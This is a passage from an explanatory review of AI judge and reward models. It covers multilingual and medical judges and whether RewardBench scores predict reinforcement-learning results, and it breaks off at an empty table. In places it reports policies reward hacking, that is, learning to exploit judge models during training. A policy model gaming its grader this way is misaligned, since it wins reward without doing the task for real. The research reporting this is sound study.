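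These results are a good guide for choosing among the tested judges, but they don't show that fine-tuning is useless. The prompted models are newer than the base models of the fine-tuned judges, and neither study fine-tuned its best open model for comparison. Lushtaku and colleagues also left out newer judge models such as FARE.

### What is left for specialised judges

Specialised training can still help with privacy when hardware is limited. A 31B model may be too large for a clinic or small company to run, but a 3.8B judge such as Flow Judge fits on a gaming graphics card. If training makes the small judge accurate enough for a narrow task, the organisation can keep its data on the premises.

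Training also gives developers more control over the grading standard. Google makes Gemma and Alibaba makes Qwen, so an evaluator who prompts either model still relies on a company whose models compete with those being graded. The company can't change a downloaded copy, but its preferences are already in the weights. A developer who trains a judge on published human labels can show where the standard came from, though the judge may still inherit preferences from the base model.

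## How well do judge models work in other languages and specialised fields?

Most of the judges so far were trained to grade general requests in English. Extra training in another language or a specialised field usually makes a small judge better at grading in that area. One medical judge improved markedly on a task after training on only 93 scored answers. But the gains are often narrower than they appear from the headline results, and a prompted frontier model sometimes grades just as well.

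### Hercule: translated questions and English references

*Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Hercule, a set of judges trained for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Because reference answers are scarce in most languages but plentiful in English, Hercule compares an answer in, say, Telugu with a reference answer in English. The question is also in Telugu, while the rubric and Hercule's feedback are in English.

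Each language has its own judge, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on the Feedback Collection, a dataset GPT-4 generated for Prometheus. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, giving 100,000 examples per language. Human experts checked 100 translations in each language and rejected fewer than 5%.

GPT-4o wrote answers to 500 test questions, each answer meant to earn a set score. Hercule's scores had an average kappa of 0.73 with these intended scores, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o's. But Hercule had trained on answers made in much the same way. In a harder test, native speakers scored 100 answers per language from three ordinary chatbots. The table gives each judge's correlation with the native speakers' scores.

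| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Hercule 8B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Hercule's lead is smaller here, and it did worse than GPT-4o in Hindi. With 100 answers, a correlation of 0.6 has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the ranking within any one language is uncertain. Hercule still matched a model 50 times its size, which is a good result.

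Doddapaneni and colleagues also tested each judge on languages it had not trained on. These figures are kappas on the 500-question test.

| Training language | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o, prompted) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
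| Hindi | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| The language tested | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The judge trained on English nearly failed in Hindi, while the one trained on French did well. French is not much closer to Hindi than English is, so the French judge probably did better because it had been trained to compare an answer in one language with a reference in another. In German, French, Hindi and Urdu, the results support Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that judges trained on other languages clearly beat large proprietary models, but in Bengali and Telugu these judges only matched GPT-4o or fell slightly below it. Llama's way of splitting text into tokens may partly explain the Telugu result, since it pushed about 20% of Telugu examples past the judge's 4,096-token limit.

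Using English references did not hurt performance. A French judge scored 0.75 when trained with English references, 0.73 with French ones and 0.67 with none. Merging the six judges by averaging their weights gave a model with an average kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for one model trained on all six languages. Prometheus 2 had also shown that merging worked better than joint training.

### M-Prometheus: data written in each language

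M-Prometheus was trained on data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote new questions and answers directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi rather than translating existing ones. Using Prometheus's 1,000 rubrics, Claude produced 10,000 scored answers and 10,000 comparisons per language, about half with a reference answer in the same language. It also wrote 80,000 scored translations of varying quality. The rubrics and feedback stayed in English.

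*M-Prometheus* compares the finished judges with GPT-4o and with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. MM-Eval covers up to 18 languages and consists mostly of text by native speakers. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages. The last column shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and human ratings of translated book excerpts.

| Judge | MM-Eval, % | M-RewardBench, % | RewardBench (English), % | Book translation |
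|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.9 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 0.154 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 63.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 0.408 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 0.177 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 0.394 |

The paper's claim that M-Prometheus outperforms GPT-4o is true of MM-Eval and book translation, but GPT-4o leads by six points on M-RewardBench. Training helped most with language-specific problems, such as noticing when an answer switches language partway through. On general questions, the 7B and 14B judges did slightly worse than the models they started from, even when the questions were translated.

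The next table shows what each kind of data contributed. Every trained version starts from Qwen2.5 7B, and its training data includes Prometheus 2's English data. For the last column, the judge picked the best of 30 answers by a small Qwen model in French, Chinese and Hindi. The figure is the expected win rate of those picks over the small model's usual answers.

| Training data | MM-Eval, % | M-RewardBench, % | Book translation | Win rate, % |
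|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 78.0 | 0.177 | 55.9 |
| English only | 64.6 | 78.2 | 0.284 | 61.4 |
| English and 3 languages, translated | 62.8 | 78.2 | 0.222 | 66.5 |
| English and 3 languages, written natively | 64.8 | 76.9 | 0.316 | 68.7 |
| English and 5 languages, written natively | 66.2 | 77.6 | 0.337 | 66.1 |
| English and scored translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 0.422 | 59.7 |

Training on English judge data alone lowered the MM-Eval score, and adding native data in five languages only restored it. Only adding the scored translations raised it above the untuned model's score. Native data did better than translated data in three of the four columns, but its 2.2-point lead in win rate may not mean much, since adding two more languages lowered the win rate by 2.6 points.

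Doddapaneni and colleagues found translated data effective for training their judge, Hercule. M-Prometheus suggests this may be because Hercule's test was itself a translation. That can't fully explain the result, because Hercule also did well at picking answers in the M-Prometheus paper's own test, with a win rate of 64.9% against 62.6% for the English-trained Prometheus 2 7B.

The choice of base model mattered more than any of this. With the same English training data, switching from Mistral 7B to Qwen2.5 7B added 10 points on MM-Eval and 14 on M-RewardBench. Surprisingly, a base model designed for the target languages was not the best choice in either project. EuroLLM and Aya, both highly multilingual, made worse judges than Qwen on MM-Eval. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests on Bengali, Hindi and Telugu, Sarvam 2B, built for Indian languages, averaged 0.57, while the general-purpose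 Gemma 2B averaged 0.62.

### Multilingual judges in 2026

Later work supports keeping the instructions in English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that English rubrics made fine-tuned judges more consistent across languages, and that training on several languages worked better for Spanish and Basque than training on one. But when the training data came from a different domain, fine-tuning could make a judge worse, and the untuned model was often the safer choice.

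*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompted judges grade more leniently in languages with less training data and give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. A company could therefore conclude that its chatbot is better in Swahili than in German when only the grading differs. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the judge and the prompt separately in each language before use.

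### Lynx: is the answer supported by the document?

Many companies use chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, such as manuals or policies. Patronus AI released Lynx in 2024 to catch answers that go beyond the document. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes Lynx as a fine-tuned Llama 3, in 8B and 70B sizes, that reasons and then outputs PASS or FAIL. Answers are judged only against the document, so if the document gives a dose and the answer adds that patients should take the drug with food, the answer should fail even if the advice is sound.

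According to *HalluGuard* (2025), Lynx outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were leading models when Lynx was released. Its training data came partly from CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench, which researchers also use to test hallucination detectors. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* therefore leaves out Lynx's results on those four datasets, and a buyer comparing detectors should do the same.

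### Trained metrics against general models

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that people who build reward models have neglected older research on metrics for translations and summaries, and supports this with two small experiments.

One comparison uses difficult pairs of translations from M-RewardBench. CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, competes with the two general models that had done best on these pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

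| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |

CometKiwi had the best score for translations into Chinese and nearly the best for translations into German, a strong result for its size. It did much worse on translations into English and came last on average. The general models in this experiment were prompted judges, so it provides little evidence about reward models trained on preferences.

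The other experiment is stronger evidence. It uses SEAHORSE, a large set of human judgments on summaries in several languages. The task is to judge whether the article supports the summary, much as Lynx does for answers. A metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's own training data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. The best of the prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.50.

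Those two reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that both models rely on the same features. The labels may also reflect annotators' habits that the trained metric learned but a prompted model could not have learned. In that case, the metric is better at predicting these annotators' labels, but not necessarily at spotting unsupported claims.

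Even in translation, most metrics do badly on books, where the grader has to follow a long passage. M-Prometheus's improvement on book excerpts suggests that a language model trained on scored translations can fill this gap.

### FARE-Code: grading tests for programs

Programmers use test cases to check that a program gives the right output, but a test can be wrong. For example, a test that expects a sorting program to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 would reject every correct program. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* describes FARE-Code, a version of the FARE 20B judge trained on 15,000 additional pairs about code. The paper reports that FARE-Code is 65% better than its original base model, GPT-OSS-20B, at judging test case quality.

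The 65% is a relative gain. FARE's general judge training raised accuracy by 11.7 points and the code training by another 10.5, which implies a rise from about 34% to 56%. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32% despite being a larger model.

The GPT-OSS models might have done better with more reasoning, but the developers ran them on the low reasoning setting to keep them fast. They did not test GPT-5 on this task, so it is unclear whether FARE-Code would beat a frontier model at it. They also compared FARE-Code only on coding tasks, so the results would not show any loss of skill elsewhere.

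### A medical judge trained without doctors' labels

Medicine has neither an answer key nor a cheap source of labels. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained a judge to find errors in medical text without asking doctors to label the training data. GPT-4o wrote a clean output for each input, such as a summary of an X-ray report, and a second one with planted errors at one of four levels of severity. It then graded both outputs, and a formula measured how well the grades matched the plan:

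score = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

Here c is the grade of the clean output, d is the grade of the damaged one and δ is the planned damage, all from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk). Aali and colleagues kept examples that scored at least 0.9. Suppose the planned damage was 0.67 and GPT-4o graded the clean output 0 and the damaged one 0.33. The score is 1 − (0 + 0.116 + 0.116)/6, or 0.96, so the example is kept. The filter removes large mismatches but lets through errors of one level, and the judge then learns GPT-4o's grade.

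Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs. One output was a summary that read "Suggestive of pneumonia", although nothing in the original report suggested pneumonia. The physician rated this high risk, while an untuned model rated it low risk. Training raised Qwen3 4B's F1 score across the four risk levels from 0.428 to 0.527, just below the 0.545 of GPT-4o, its teacher. The test outputs also contained planted errors, which probably helped the trained model's score.

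On new tasks, training improved the judge's results for simplified radiology reports (0.390 to 0.537) and Spanish translations (0.364 to 0.424) but worsened them for notes from doctor-patient conversations (0.552 to 0.490). When the judge only had to decide whether an output was safe to use, training mainly reduced false alarms. It correctly passed 75% of safe outputs, up from 64%, but caught 84% of unsafe ones, down from 86%, a trade-off that a hospital might not want.

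### PrecepTron: learning from a few physician scores

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) used physicians' scores to train PrecepTron, a judge that grades diagnoses, treatment decisions and clinical notes. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each rubric has its own set of added weights, trained on scores from 2 to 46 cases per task.

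The table shows how often each grader agreed with physicians on two of the five tasks. Scores count as agreeing if they differ by at most one point on a five-point scale for the published cases, or by at most 10% of the maximum score for the 19-point rubric.

| Grader | Diagnosis of published cases, % | 19-point diagnosis rubric, % |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 92 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B, untuned | 82 | 46 |
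| PrecepTron | 92 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 30 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged | 83 | 44 |

The gain on the 19-point rubric was measured on 93 scored answers to only two cases. PrecepTron matched or beat the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. The result is less clear for one of those three, emergency cases, because its raw agreement improved but its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

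On three tasks, at least one frontier model also reached the physicians' level, but it was not always the same one. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and Claude only 28%, although Claude was the best frontier model on three other tasks. A hospital would need physician scores to find out which model to trust, and a few dozen of those scores may be enough to train a judge instead.

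The comparison gives PrecepTron an advantage, because it learned how a particular group of physicians scores, while the frontier models were given only the published rubric. When Buckley and colleagues put five scored examples in the prompt for Qwen3 32B, its agreement on clinical notes fell from 76% to 67%. A frontier model might make better use of the examples, but they did not test this. PrecepTron also reflects its physicians' preferences, so reproducing a study's result with it does not show that other physicians would agree.

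Other medical studies find that prompted judges are stricter or more lenient than physicians. In *MAM-AI* (2026), physicians marked 77% of rubric criteria as met. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer, while the largest open models marked too many. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with physicians 77% of the time, so a useless judge can still score high on overall agreement. Physicians are also an imperfect standard, since two of them agreed on only 75.6% of identical items in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test (kappa 0.51).

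### When specialising helps

The amount of data a judge needs seems to depend on what it has to learn. PrecepTron's base model could already follow a medical argument, so a few scores were enough to teach it how strict to be. FARE-Code had to learn a harder skill and used 15,000 pairs. More data is not always better. When Aali and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on its own gradings, the 3% that passed their filter raised its F1 score from 0.128 to 0.221, while the full set raised it only to 0.136.

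The loss of general ability was small where researchers measured it. M-Prometheus 14B lost 2.7 points on English RewardBench. With LoRA, a developer can avoid this loss by switching off the added weights for other work. The larger danger is using a specialised judge slightly outside its field. The medical judge, for example, got worse on conversation notes.

General models have closed part of the gap with fine-tuned judges. The multilingual results compare small judges with GPT-4o, so they are out of date as a guide to current frontier models. The medical and summary results include newer models, and there the remaining advantage of fine-tuning seems to be mostly that the judge matches a particular group of graders. This helps a hospital that wants to apply its own physicians' standard to thousands of answers, but not one that wants to find errors those physicians would miss.

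## Does a high benchmark score predict a better-trained model?

A grader with a high score on a benchmark such as RewardBench will usually pick good answers in best-of-N sampling. The score predicts much less reliably how good a policy will become after reinforcement learning with that grader. A very low score predicts a bad result, but among decent graders other things matter more, such as whether the grader suits the policy and how widely it spaces its scores. Most of the evidence comes from scalar reward models, though two studies from 2026 included generative judges.

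### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

The first RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so random guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's four parts as ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The pairs include LLMBar's adversarial answers, correct and buggy versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse.

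*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the grader must rank the correct one first, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users.

| Category | Prompts | What the best answer does | Source of the labels |
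|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote, then a hand check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as it should | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a hand check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
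| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | Written and checked by hand |

The Ties category has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good grader should score every rainbow colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right answers' scores.

The overall score weights the six categories equally, so a prompt in a smaller category counts more. One prompt about precise instructions moves the score by 0.10 points, and one Focus prompt moves it by only 0.03. Leading graders scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best grader in the 2025 paper was a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, at 84.1%, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.5%.

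Some published scores on this test are not comparable. Lai and colleagues, who developed R-Align, split each item into three pairs and left out Ties, which is why their judges scored around 90%. If a judge is right on 88% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would pick the correct answer over all three wrong ones only 0.88³ = 68% of the time.

### Two early tests of predictive value

Researchers test whether a benchmark is predictive by training or selecting policies with several graders and checking whether the graders with higher scores produce better policies. The studies below do this for RewardBench, its successor and PPE, but not for JudgeBench.

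Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did it without human raters. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B and flipped the labels on a different share of the training pairs for each. They then treated one model as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect graders. Using each model as the standard in turn gave 10 × 9 = 90 combinations. For each one they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

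ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is a policy's average score under the true standard. π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the imperfect grader, and π* is the policy trained on the true standard. If J is 1.0 for π₀, 2.2 for π and 3.0 for π*, the ratio is (2.2 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 0.6.

RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because graders with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments. The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which allows more reward hacking than usual.

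The most predictive test pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Testing the graders on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead. They had nine scalar reward models each score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each model's preferences. Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and some untuned models. Five of the nine policies scored 1189 to 1216, above the untuned Llama's 1178. The other four scored about the same as it, at 1172 to 1176.

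Accuracy on PPE's human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation that Frick and colleagues put at 77%. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because all nine graders were popular models that did well on it, so their scores differed little.

With nine graders, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before singling out the best. PPE's pairs, the final votes and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark had an advantage it wouldn't have for a policy with different users. The result applies only to DPO on a fixed set of answers, where training can't turn up new answers that the grader overrates.

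### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a grader on the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B. For best-of-N, the model generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

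This correlation depends partly on using a fairly weak model to write the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers from those models were already right, so the choice of grader made less difference.

The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO with 17 reward models. The table gives the range of scores in each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Tulu scored 54.1 before PPO.

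| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, trained on similar prompts to PPO's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also performed best in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for a reward model that scored 49.8. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained base and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor match for a policy even when both come from the same base.

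The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three poor ones. The benchmark was useful for ruling out the poor models, but choosing the highest scorer among the rest would have been a mistake. There was little difference to predict among the nine well-matched models, whose policies finished within 1.2 points of one another.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. They found the same pattern with the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE. The experiment doesn't establish why a mismatch between the reward model and the policy does harm, and it covers only scalar models and one policy.

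### When a correct ranking teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of how an accurate grader can fail. Benchmarks check only whether the grader ranks answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance:

Var = Σ p(y) × (r(y) − r̄)²

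Here p(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, r(y) is the answer's score and r̄ is the policy's average score. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is provably at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

Suppose a policy writes one of four answers to a question, each with probability 0.25.

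| Answer | True quality | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.0005 | 0.125 |

Grader 1 is perfectly accurate, while Grader 2 wrongly prefers B to A. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and a training step changes that weight by

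p(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the policy's average true quality by about 0.002 with Grader 1 and 0.031 with Grader 2, or 14 times as much. If training continued for long enough, Grader 1 would lead the policy to A and Grader 2 only to B.

Multiplying Grader 1's scores by a constant would fix the problem if these were the only answers it ever graded. But it may use the rest of its range for answers that this policy almost never writes, such as gibberish. The same grader could then work well for training a weaker policy that does write gibberish. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the best grader can depend on the starting policy.

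None of this affects best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice there. This fits the closer link between benchmark scores and best-of-N results.

Experiments on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, tested the theory, with another reward model standing in for true quality. Five graders were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed close together. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The policy improved more slowly with the squeezed grader than with less accurate ones. Early in training, it improved more with an imperfect grader than with the true standard, although policies trained on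 imperfect graders levelled off sooner.

Six graders, one of them designed to have this flaw, are too few for the exact correlations to mean much. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the one that had the highest variance for every policy raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise as much.

Graders that did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing graders on the policy's own answers. The results may differ because the two teams made their graders differently. Flipping labels at random makes a grader worse on all kinds of answers, while training it on one model's answers can leave it weak on another's.

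### What GRPO's rescaling changes

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which compares each score with the average of the others but does not adjust for how far apart they are. Standard GRPO does adjust. It replaces each score with

(r − r̄) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores in the group.

In the example, if a group contains each answer once, Grader 1's scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and Grader 2's become 0.85, 1.13, −0.85 and −1.13. The same training step now raises average quality by about 0.095 with Grader 1 and 0.087 with Grader 2, so Grader 1, the accurate grader, is slightly better from the start. Small gaps alone are therefore much less of a problem for GRPO.

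Rescaling can't help when a grader gives every answer in the group the same score, because there is no difference to enlarge, and this can easily happen with a judge that writes whole-number scores. Rescaling enlarges random error along with real differences. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, this error adds 0.0025 to the variance. Real differences then make up only about 17% of the variance in Grader 1's scores, but 98% in Grader 2's. A generative judge that samples its critiques has this kind of error, so the spacing of its scores still matters after rescaling.

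Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but they were testing whether different policies need different graders, so those runs don't isolate the effect of rescaling.

### Errors that help

Some grading errors can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) divide errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which shares several researchers with the other theory paper. An error is usually harmless if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the answer's score is below the policy's average. For example, giving a terrible answer 0.1 instead of 0 changes little.

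A grading error can help training when it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy writes often. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer (quality 0.6) half the time, the best answer (1.0) 5% of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. Its average quality is 0.35. By the rule above, an accurate grader raises the mediocre answer's weight by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.35) = 0.125 and the best answer's by only 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.35) ≈ 0.033, so the policy could keep favoring the mediocre answer for a long time.

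If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average score falls to 0.05. The best answer's weight now rises by 0.048, and the mediocre answer's falls by 0.025. Average quality rises more slowly at first, but the policy is moving towards the best answer. By the same reasoning, partial credit may backfire when the policy is much more likely to write a partly correct answer than a fully correct one.

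Shang and colleagues used this theory to design versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each error does. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the quality of trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations could still be weak. The proofs also assume a simplified policy that answers a single prompt, and they are more useful for explaining why accuracy falls short than for finding a replacement.

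### Do good reasons predict better policies?

Lai and colleagues use a stricter score that counts a judge's correct verdict only if the reason is also good. To test the score, they used several generative judges to train a Qwen3 8B policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to another model's, and −1 otherwise. The table gives each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and its policy's average over eight tests of maths, science, code, instruction following and chat. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9.

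| Judge | Right verdict, % | Right verdict and good reason, % | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, reward for verdict only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, reward for verdict only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM 32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | Collapsed |

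Lai and colleagues report that the policy's average correlated at 0.366 with the share of verdicts that were right, but at 0.947 with the share that were both right and well reasoned. The pattern was similar on RewardBench 2 (0.382 and 0.924) and PPE (0.220 and 0.963).

The paper doesn't state how many judges these figures cover, but the published correlations are consistent with the seven judges in the table. Much of the contrast comes from RRM 32B. It was about as accurate as Qwen3 14B but gave bad reasons far more often, and the policy trained with it got much worse during training. Without RRM 32B, the HelpSteer3 correlations are about 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.90 for verdicts with good reasons, but six judges are too few to establish that difference.

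RRM's failure is still evidence that accuracy can miss a serious problem. Liu and colleagues (discussed in the next section) also found opposite outcomes from judges with nearly equal agreement. In the table, however, the 14B judge rewarded only for its verdict trained a slightly better policy than the untrained judge did, even though its reasons were worse.

### A small judge that trained the best policy

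Xie and colleagues also used their rubric judges for science answers to train policies. They trained the same 4B policy with GRPO using rewards from each of five judges. Four were probes that read a verdict from a Qwen3 model's internal state, and the fifth was a Qwen3 8B that wrote its verdicts. GPT-4o then graded the trained policies. The starting policy had scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
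|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate one trained the second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers nearly the same high score, so GRPO had little difference to learn from. This explanation fits Razin and colleagues' theory, but if the GRPO runs rescaled the scores, small differences between scores would do harm mainly where they were mostly error.

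The probes learned from GPT-4o's labels, so GPT-4o's final scores may favour them over the written judge. Such a bias can't explain the differences among the probes. In a blind check, people preferred the answers of the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the starting policy's on 72 of 100 questions, so the improvement was real. The fixed test also doesn't quite match the training runs, because Xie and colleagues refitted the 1.7B probe on a smaller set of 500 answers before using it for rewards.

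The study covers one policy and one set of science questions, so it doesn't show that 1.7B is the best size in general. Xie and colleagues chose their judge by comparing the trained policies instead of the accuracy scores. The runs they timed took about nine to eleven hours, so a developer with a small policy has time to try several judges this way.

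## What happens when an open judge model supplies the reward?

Open judge models can supply useful rewards for reinforcement learning, most clearly when they compare a policy's answers with known correct answers. Using them for open-ended requests is riskier. In the most thorough experiment so far, policies learned to exploit both judges that reasoned and judges that didn't. Developers of large open models still use trained judges for chat, but they mostly choose very large ones and combine them with rewards that a program can check.

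### Which developers do this?

Reinforcement learning with rewards from programs or rubric-based graders is now a standard stage of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Several developers have published which graders they used. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its fully open models in *Olmo 3* (2025), and the shopping company Shopee did so for CompassMax-V3-Thinking in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025). NVIDIA did so for its Nemotron models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

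| Policy | Grader | Type of grader | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
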